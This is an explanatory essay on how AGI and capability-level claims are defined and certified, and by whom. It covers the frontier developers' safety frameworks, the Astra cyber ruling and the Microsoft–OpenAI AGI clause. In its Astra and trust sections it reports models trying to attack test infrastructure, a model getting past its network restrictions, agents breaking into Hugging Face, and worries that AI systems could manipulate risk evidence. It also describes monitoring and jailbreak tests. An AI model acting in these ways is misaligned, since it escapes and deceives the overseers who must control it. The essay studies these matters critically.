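# Who decides that an AI system has reached AGI or a new capability level

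## What it takes to declare that an AI system has reached AGI or a new level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for AI that roughly matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what the term covers. This disagreement was harmless until money and rules began to depend on the term. For some years, commercial rights in the agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on it.

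Besides AGI, a system can reach a level, which is a named step on a published scale. Some scales rank general ability, and others rank danger. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, proposed the best-known ability scale, which runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels and prescribes precautions for each.

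Declaring that an AI system has reached AGI or a new level takes both evidence of what it can do and a rule for deciding whether that is enough. Sample essays can show that a chatbot writes short essays as well as most adults, but calling it an AGI also requires a rule that turns its results on essays, arithmetic and everything else into a yes or a no. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of chatbots on the lowest level of their scale, reasoning that breadth without reliable answers is not enough. Further testing would not have settled the disagreement, because the two groups had different rules for interpreting the results.

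### Who does what in a ruling

Ruling on whether an AI system has reached AGI involves much the same jobs as a driving test, where a ministry writes the standard, a learner claims to be ready, an examiner watches the driving and rules on it, and a licence follows. In the case of AGI, nobody has settled who should do most of these jobs.

Declaring that an AI system has reached AGI or a new level involves three jobs: writing the criterion a system must meet, producing evidence about the system, and declaring that it meets the criterion. The developer will often make the declaration, since it sees the model first. Producing the evidence involves discretion, because whoever runs the tests also chooses the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including its tools, but they admit that the intelligence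 a tester credits to a model then depends on the harness.

Verification is a second party's ruling on whether the declaration is correct. The certifier is the person or body whose ruling counts for a stated purpose. A betting site and a regulator could both rule on the same model without either binding the other, because their purposes differ. Whoever has the power to revise the criterion can reverse a verdict by changing it after seeing the results, even if the model stays the same. A verdict may lead to a payment, a new safeguard or the end of a contractual right, though sometimes it leads only to news coverage.

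One organisation can do several of these jobs. A company that writes its own criterion, runs its own tests and announces the outcome may well be right, but outsiders have less reason to trust its conclusion than if someone else had done part of the work.

### Four kinds of definition

The economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because the effect on work is a large part of why people care about AGI. But the Charter gives no test, names no judge and has no procedure for revising the definition. It also leaves open whether a system counts if it could do most jobs but nobody uses it for them. Morris and colleagues point out that a system produces economic value only once people deploy it, and that law or public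 resistance can prevent the deployment of a capable system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) raises the converse objection that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. He also says that AI laboratories alone should not make the key decisions about AI.

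The DeepMind ladder belongs to a second kind, which measures both performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of that group, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Generality is whether the system performs at that level on one clearly scoped task or on a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. So a Competent AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It doesn't need to have a body or to have been deployed. Morris and colleagues wrote in September 2023 that ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were "Emerging AGI" and that no public system had reached Competent, the level they thought closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

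Morris and colleagues supply no benchmark for deciding whether a system has reached a new level, and they only guess that the pass mark will be very high and probably below 100%. They say that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it falls short, but that at some point the remaining failures become too odd to matter. They do not say who should judge when that point has come. They also call for a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, but leave open who would agree on them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of it.

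Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, supply some of the missing detail by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including attention, reasoning and social cognition. People and AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and each system's profile would show what share of the human sample it beats on each faculty. The researchers say an independent third party should audit the tasks and results. So far this is a plan, and the paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. The researchers think existing benchmarks cannot yet support real ones. They also changed the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a task such as programming, that group's median will be far below the median among people who can program, so the choice of group can greatly raise or lower the standard a system must meet.

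Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this in ten domains, worth 10 points each, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. They count a system as AGI if it scores the full 100. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

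Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a single number like this invites misuse. A system could score 90 with no long-term memory, making it what they call an amnesiac, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also concede that other weightings would be reasonable. A score of 100 describes somebody who has mastered everything on the list, which is much more than "well-educated" suggests to most readers. Anyone may grade a system and publish a score, and readers may decide whether the grader's judgment is reasonable. This openness is admirable, but if one grader arrives at 100 and another at 85, nobody has the authority to decide between them.

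François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects skill as the measure of intelligence. A developer can produce skill at any known task with enough training or built-in knowledge, and that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles put this idea into practice. The paper treats general intelligence as a spectrum and calls AGI in an absolute sense an unsound goal, so anyone who wants to use its definition to decide whether a system has reached AGI has to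 add a threshold.

### One claim under five definitions

These definitions can give different verdicts on the same claim. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, Aguilera Briones (2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from arguments that circulated between 2023 and 2025, rather than quoting any one person, and tested it against the four kinds of definition above and a looser one that defines AGI as a system that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks.

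| Definition | What it counts | Result for the claim | Who certifies, on Aguilera Briones's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Output on a chosen set of tasks | Passes, if one accepts the choice of tasks | Not applicable: no organisation stands behind this wording |
| Economic (the Charter) | Human work replaced | Undecided without evidence of broad labour substitution | Nobody |
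| Performance and generality (Morris and colleagues) | Place on a grid of depth and breadth | Fails: "Emerging" only | Nobody beyond the authors' own ratings |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Parity across ten domains | Fails: severe gaps, above all in long-term memory | The authors, with their own tests |
| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Fails: the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of a private puzzle set | A public competition, on tasks its organisers design |

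The loose definition in the first row and the psychometric definition in the fourth can both compare a system with a well-educated adult, but they lead to opposite conclusions. Under the loose definition, the system only has to beat that adult at a good number of tasks, chosen by the person making the claim. Under the psychometric definition, it has to match the adult in every area, including the system's weakest. People usually word the claim as if the system met the psychometric definition, although it only has to meet the loose one.

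A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that a system that already does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do shouldn't also have to match the adult's memory or solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones does not try to refute this, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another. People may make that argument, but they should make it openly and disclose their own stake in the result. A sixth position is to decline to answer yes or no, because any definition of intelligence builds in a view about which abilities matter. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) takes a related position.

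The last column of the table comes from the part of the framework that deals with power. Aguilera Briones grades each definition as high, partial or low on five technical points:

- whether it yields a usable test
- whether it requires breadth
- whether it is explicit about autonomy
- whether it fixes a standard of comparison
- whether it stays stable over time

No definition gets top marks on all five counts, and the loose definition that lets the claim pass scores low on four. A separate, ungraded audit then covers who wrote the criterion, what interests they have in the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the criterion and what they must disclose when they do.

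It makes sense to keep the audit separate from the grades, because the precision of a definition doesn't determine whether its judge is honest. The audit also shows differences that a blanket complaint about self-interest would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote the capability thresholds in their own safety policies and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one, though Anthropic's policy states an ambition to bring in outside review. The 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI went further by giving verification to outside experts, but the public could not read the whole contract or appeal.

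The audit seems slightly wrong in one row, which lists Hendrycks and colleagues as the certifiers of their own test, although they invite anyone to do the grading. The test has too many possible certifiers, and none of them has final authority.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim, set the criteria and assigned every grade, and calls the exercise a plausibility argument. No second evaluator has applied the scheme to check whether it produces the same grades. The preprint also discloses that its author would benefit professionally if institutions adopted the framework. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 sources, so the three failures are not evidence about models released in 2026.

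The preprint presents the definitions as disagreeing about the same systems, but the "Emerging" rating is for chatbots of September 2023, the psychometric scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the 24% figure is for entries in a 2025 competition. Some of the spread in the table could come from differences between the systems, a possibility the preprint does not address.

The central point survives this, because it needs only one system and two definitions. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 with Hendrycks and colleagues and so was not an AGI by their rule. Anyone free to choose the tasks could have taken the same model's full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and announced that it was. Somebody has to settle which rule applies and then apply it, and there are six main answers to who that should be:

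1. The developer should decide, because it knows the model best and has the test results before anyone else.
2. A panel named in a contract should decide, so that neither side of a deal rules alone on a word that moves money between them.
3. A verified test score should decide, with the keepers of the test confirming the number.
4. Rules written in advance should decide, as they do on forecasting platforms and in bets, where a text fixed beforehand says what will count and who will read the evidence.
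5. A public or industry-wide authority should decide, because the consequences reach people who never signed anything.
6. Nobody should decide, either because laws and contracts can refer to specific capabilities and leave AGI out of it, or because no ruling on such a disputed word could command assent.

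## The view that the developer should decide

Developers already make most of the judgments about their own models' capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each do so under a safety framework, a published policy that ties capability levels to required safeguards. OpenAI's board also once had the power to declare AGI under the company's contract with Microsoft. None of the three frameworks has a level called AGI, but the levels they do have show how developers behave when they must judge their own products.

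The first argument for letting the developer decide is that it has the most information about the model. Its staff can test a model before the public knows it exists, and they can switch off the refusals and filters that the released version will have. They also have records of how the model behaved in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. These pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. An outsider who gets a week with a finished model does not have comparable access.

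The developer can also decide faster than an outside panel, which would probably need days to arrange access to the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, concerned Astra, a model still in development. Tests from "the past few days" had led OpenAI to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous cybersecurity level in its framework, and the company was already pausing some of its work on the model.

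Someone has to act on the verdict, and only the developer can stop its own training run. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a "Control Room" with which OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. The developer may also face legal consequences if it gets the answer wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, notes that new laws increasingly include these policies in their reporting requirements. OpenAI now has a separate document for legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on who is responsible for managing risk. A company that has to answer for a judgment has a fair claim to make that judgment, though it also has a reason to prefer the answer that costs it less.

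### How OpenAI declares a level

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability levels that the rewrite kept. A model is High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, because the model could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

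In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, everyone who handles a model's evaluation before it reaches the board works for OpenAI. Staff run the tests and assemble the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends what safeguards the model needs, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI publishes its findings in a system card, a report released with the model.

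Those people have a good deal of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 rewrite, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be and has almost nothing on the tests themselves. The critique also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is, if anything, looser on procedure. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but doesn't specify which ones the group sees or who chooses them.

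### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind do it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic now plans for future models using four capability thresholds instead of AI Safety Levels. The thresholds cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

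Anthropic discusses whether its models have crossed these thresholds in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the models and draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have made it. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. If Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

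Anthropic may redact the public version but has to disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees get the full text. The Trust can ask for an outside review at any time, and nobody can serve as a reviewer without its approval.

The policy requires outside review only when Anthropic has heavily redacted a report that covers a model past the automated research threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewritten policy, describes that threshold as a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. If it wrongly decided that a model had not, the review most likely to catch the mistake would not happen unless the Trust stepped in. Anthropic also commissions a separate outside check about once a year, but this covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

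Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works similarly. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. In the February 2025 version, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response once a model triggers an alert, and outsiders have no vote. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists oversight and procedures for updating the policy among the features that developers' frameworks tend to share.

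### The rulings so far

Several of the best-known rulings are precautionary. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity without claiming to have proved that it was. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. It works well when the developer decides, because the developer can act on a suspicion that it would struggle to prove to a panel.

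Astra went through both stages. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security around the model and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent acting through software tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which overstated OpenAI's position. In its own statement that day, OpenAI wrote only that the model "may meet" the threshold.

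OpenAI made the full declaration on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

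Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to let an ordinary user take full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous, but it is less obvious that Astra meets the written criterion. The first condition requires exploits in "many" well-protected systems, and the post describes one browser and one operating system, plus the V8 tests. OpenAI doesn't explain why these count as "many", or whether it was relying on the second condition instead. Another examiner with the same results might have required exploits in more systems, or might have declared Astra Critical in August.

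In the same post, OpenAI also ruled that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. These are large improvements, and Astra has further layers of protection beyond its own refusals, but OpenAI does not state what refusal rate would have been too low. It had also restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

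I think that's the most important feature of the Astra case, and it applies to any scheme in which one company holds both jobs.

A company has much less to lose from a finding that its AI system is dangerous if the people who make that finding can also conclude, in the same document, that the precautions are good enough.

OpenAI has since applied the Critical label again. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on November 5. Outsiders can check part of the evidence. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes.

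In its clearest published ruling on automated research, Anthropic determined on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold then known as AI R&D-4, which concerned models able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone. The same day, it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, as it had already promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

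Developers also make declarations outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI has declared that it met its own goal of building an "automated research intern". Anthropic's research automation index estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models lead, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude tends to overrate work like its own, the index will be too high, and a second Claude model may well share the bias. Anthropic's policy also covers a more serious version of this problem. Once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants assessors to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

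### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's changelog shows how the company revised its criteria as its models got closer to meeting them. The company has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research.

Anthropic added the research threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, with one level for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 ruling, it replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for entry-level research. A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

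Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that speed would require two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has clarified this test twice. In April 2026 it explained that the speed of AI progress had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. In July it added that the test is not met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it down and the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level pace gives no particular reason to expect that. This reasoning is coherent, but both times Anthropic chose the reading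 that is harder for a model to meet.

Other changes have less of a pattern. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the original level did not justify them. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A 2025 change looks worse because of its timing. On May 14 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing the model.

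None of this proves bad faith. People learn what a threshold should have been by watching models approach it, and Anthropic publishes its changes with its reasons. But the changelog can't settle whether the company changed a threshold to avoid reaching it. The same two officers who rule on the models propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust.

OpenAI kept its definition of Critical cyber capability fixed while it was ruling on Astra, and the posts of August 7 and September 1 give the same two conditions. But it has changed the surrounding policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 rewrite of the framework let OpenAI consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported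 that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

Anthropic has also weakened the link between deciding that a model has crossed a threshold and acting on that decision. It now commits to delaying a model that has passed the research threshold mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures. It argues that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe.

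Dropping the requirement to halt may make rulings more honest, because a company that must halt development whenever it admits to crossing a line has a strong reason not to admit it. GovAI sees the new reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when Anthropic decides to proceed. But the admission also protects the public less if the company can carry on after making it.

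### How far the rulings can be trusted

Defenders of self-assessment can argue that companies don't simply give themselves the most profitable answer, since several of these rulings hurt the companies that made them. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and its largest run for longer. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this pause had "a real competitive cost". The company has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

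The argument is good but has weak points. Most of the evidence for these costs comes from OpenAI, which has not said how much revenue it lost. The August measures also came soon after OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the break-in, but it would have been under pressure to act whatever it found in Astra. A Critical rating also has some benefit for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, whose customers want it because it can break into computer systems.

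The larger difficulty is that a developer's rulings against its own interest are little evidence that its rulings in its own favor are sound. When a developer declares that its model is dangerous and accepts a delay, outsiders have good reason to believe it, much as a court gives weight to a statement that damages the person making it. When a developer finds that a model has not crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards are sufficient, it can proceed without delay, and a mistake may leave no trace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the same August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. That may have been correct, but despite the length of the report, it was still Anthropic's own judgment. Rulings like this need a second opinion far more than OpenAI's ruling on Astra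 did.

A claim to have reached AGI could bring a developer prestige and investment, or restrictions, depending on what consequences others had attached to the term. The record on dangerous capabilities, where a positive finding usually disadvantages the developer, therefore can't simply be applied to claims of AGI.

The developers themselves do not ask to keep this role permanently. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds and said "society must answer" the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

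OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a yardstick alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures to help start a common standard, but they come from its internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them.

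## The view that a panel named in a contract should decide

A company that would lose money from a developer's verdict on its own model has the hardest time accepting it. Microsoft was in that position for more than six years, because some of its rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Six months later they replaced the main terms that depended on the panel. Much of what is known about the history of this AGI clause comes from press reports about the companies' confidential documents.

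### The licence for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership on July 22, 2019, in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI*. Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman explained in the announcement that the company needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building a product. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The prefix "pre-" limited the deal, since whatever OpenAI built after reaching AGI would presumably fall outside it.

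OpenAI insisted on the AGI condition when it took Microsoft's money, according to *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary in The Daily Star. The company had promised to spread the benefits of AGI widely, so it could hardly give one investor exclusive rights to it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the financial columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors the capped return they had agreed to and saying "bye". The investors in his story have no legal recourse.

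Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. Microsoft and OpenAI put a different definition in their contract. The public first saw it in May 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (The Verge, 2026) shows that the contract reused the Charter's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but applied it to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular.

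A model with more knowledge of law, chemistry and music than anyone alive might satisfy Brockman's description, but it would fail the contract's requirement of autonomy if a person had to direct every step. The contract's wording also seems to require a single system that outperforms people at most work. The Charter refers to "systems", so one could argue that a collection of specialised systems counts as AGI under the Charter if they meet that standard together.

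OpenAI's board had the power to decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, citing The Information, describes a 2019 clause that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if the board determined that the company had achieved AGI. Brockman did not say in his announcement who would decide or how Microsoft could object. Unless the contract gave Microsoft some other remedy, Microsoft would have had to sue, and a judge would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" covers. The reported ban on building its own AGI made Microsoft's position worse, because it could not develop a replacement.

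### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a financial test for AGI, called "sufficient AGI". In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to the documents. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* also traces the definition to confidential documents.

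A profit figure looks absurd as a definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense given how OpenAI paid its investors. They could receive returns only up to a cap, and the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would get whatever was left. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of the court filings, lists Microsoft's caps:

| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap on returns |
|---|---|---|
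| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion |

These caps add up to $92 billion, which would account for most of the reported $100 billion. If that is where the figure came from, the test was meant to protect the investors, because OpenAI could not cut them off until it had built a system that could earn enough to pay them everything they were owed.

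The test would still have been hard to apply. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's, so a system would have had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. The passage in Willison requires only the ability to generate them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual profits could have taken many years to meet.

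A test of a system's ability to earn money could have come sooner, but somebody would have had to forecast its earnings, which depend on much more than the system itself. If three competitors released equally good models, prices would fall and the same system might no longer pass.

The threshold for AGI may also have been rising. According to Ithildin, the $60 billion cap was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If those increases compounded, five of them would have raised the cap to about $149 billion (60 × 1.2⁵) and Microsoft's total to about $181 billion. It is unclear whether the AGI threshold would have risen with the cap, because the press reports give only the single round figure.

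The reports also conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose. The same Decoder article says a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. This is hard to reconcile with a clause that let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's access. The companies may have softened the clause in a later agreement, or one of the reports may be wrong.

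### How the panel came about

By 2025 the clause was holding up OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm ahead of a possible stock market listing. The plan needed Microsoft's approval. The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval because it wanted the clause removed, and that OpenAI had so far refused. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's contract negotiations threaten investment and potential IPO*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the disagreement could stall billions of dollars in investment. In September the companies signed a non-binding memorandum, and Microsoft said they were still working on the final terms.

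Microsoft and OpenAI published those terms on October 28, 2025, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025). The clause remained, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone. It would still declare AGI, and "an independent expert panel" would then verify the declaration. This looks like a compromise between Microsoft, which wanted no clause, and OpenAI, which wanted to keep its board's power, though their announcement does not describe the negotiations.

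The table compares the October terms with those that replaced them in April 2026. An API is the interface that other companies' software uses to access a model, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Licence continues but is no longer exclusive |
| Exclusive home for OpenAI's API on Azure | Until AGI | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud |
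| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Limits on the computing power behind any AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's technology | Until a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
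| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, roughly 27% in October 2025 | Not tied to AGI | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

The revenue share depended most on the panel, because the October announcement gave no other end date for it. Under the published terms, OpenAI would have kept paying indefinitely if the panel never verified AGI. Microsoft's research rights were due to lapse after 2030 anyway, so verification in mid-2028 would have ended them about two and a half years early.

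The companies defined those research rights as rights to the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. The rights covered models meant only for research or internal use, but not model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft kept its rights to those. In notes on the announcement, Lockwood found the division unclear. An internal model consists largely of an architecture and weights, so the definition seems both to include and exclude it.

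The companies were also inconsistent about what would trigger each change. The revenue share and the research rights lasted until the panel verified AGI. Exclusivity lasted until AGI, but the companies didn't say who had to establish that it had been reached. The limits on Microsoft's computing power applied "prior to AGI being declared", so a declaration by OpenAI might have lifted them even if the panel later rejected it. The contract may be more precise than the public summary. If it wasn't, the companies could have agreed that the panel should decide and still argued over which changes had to wait for its decision.

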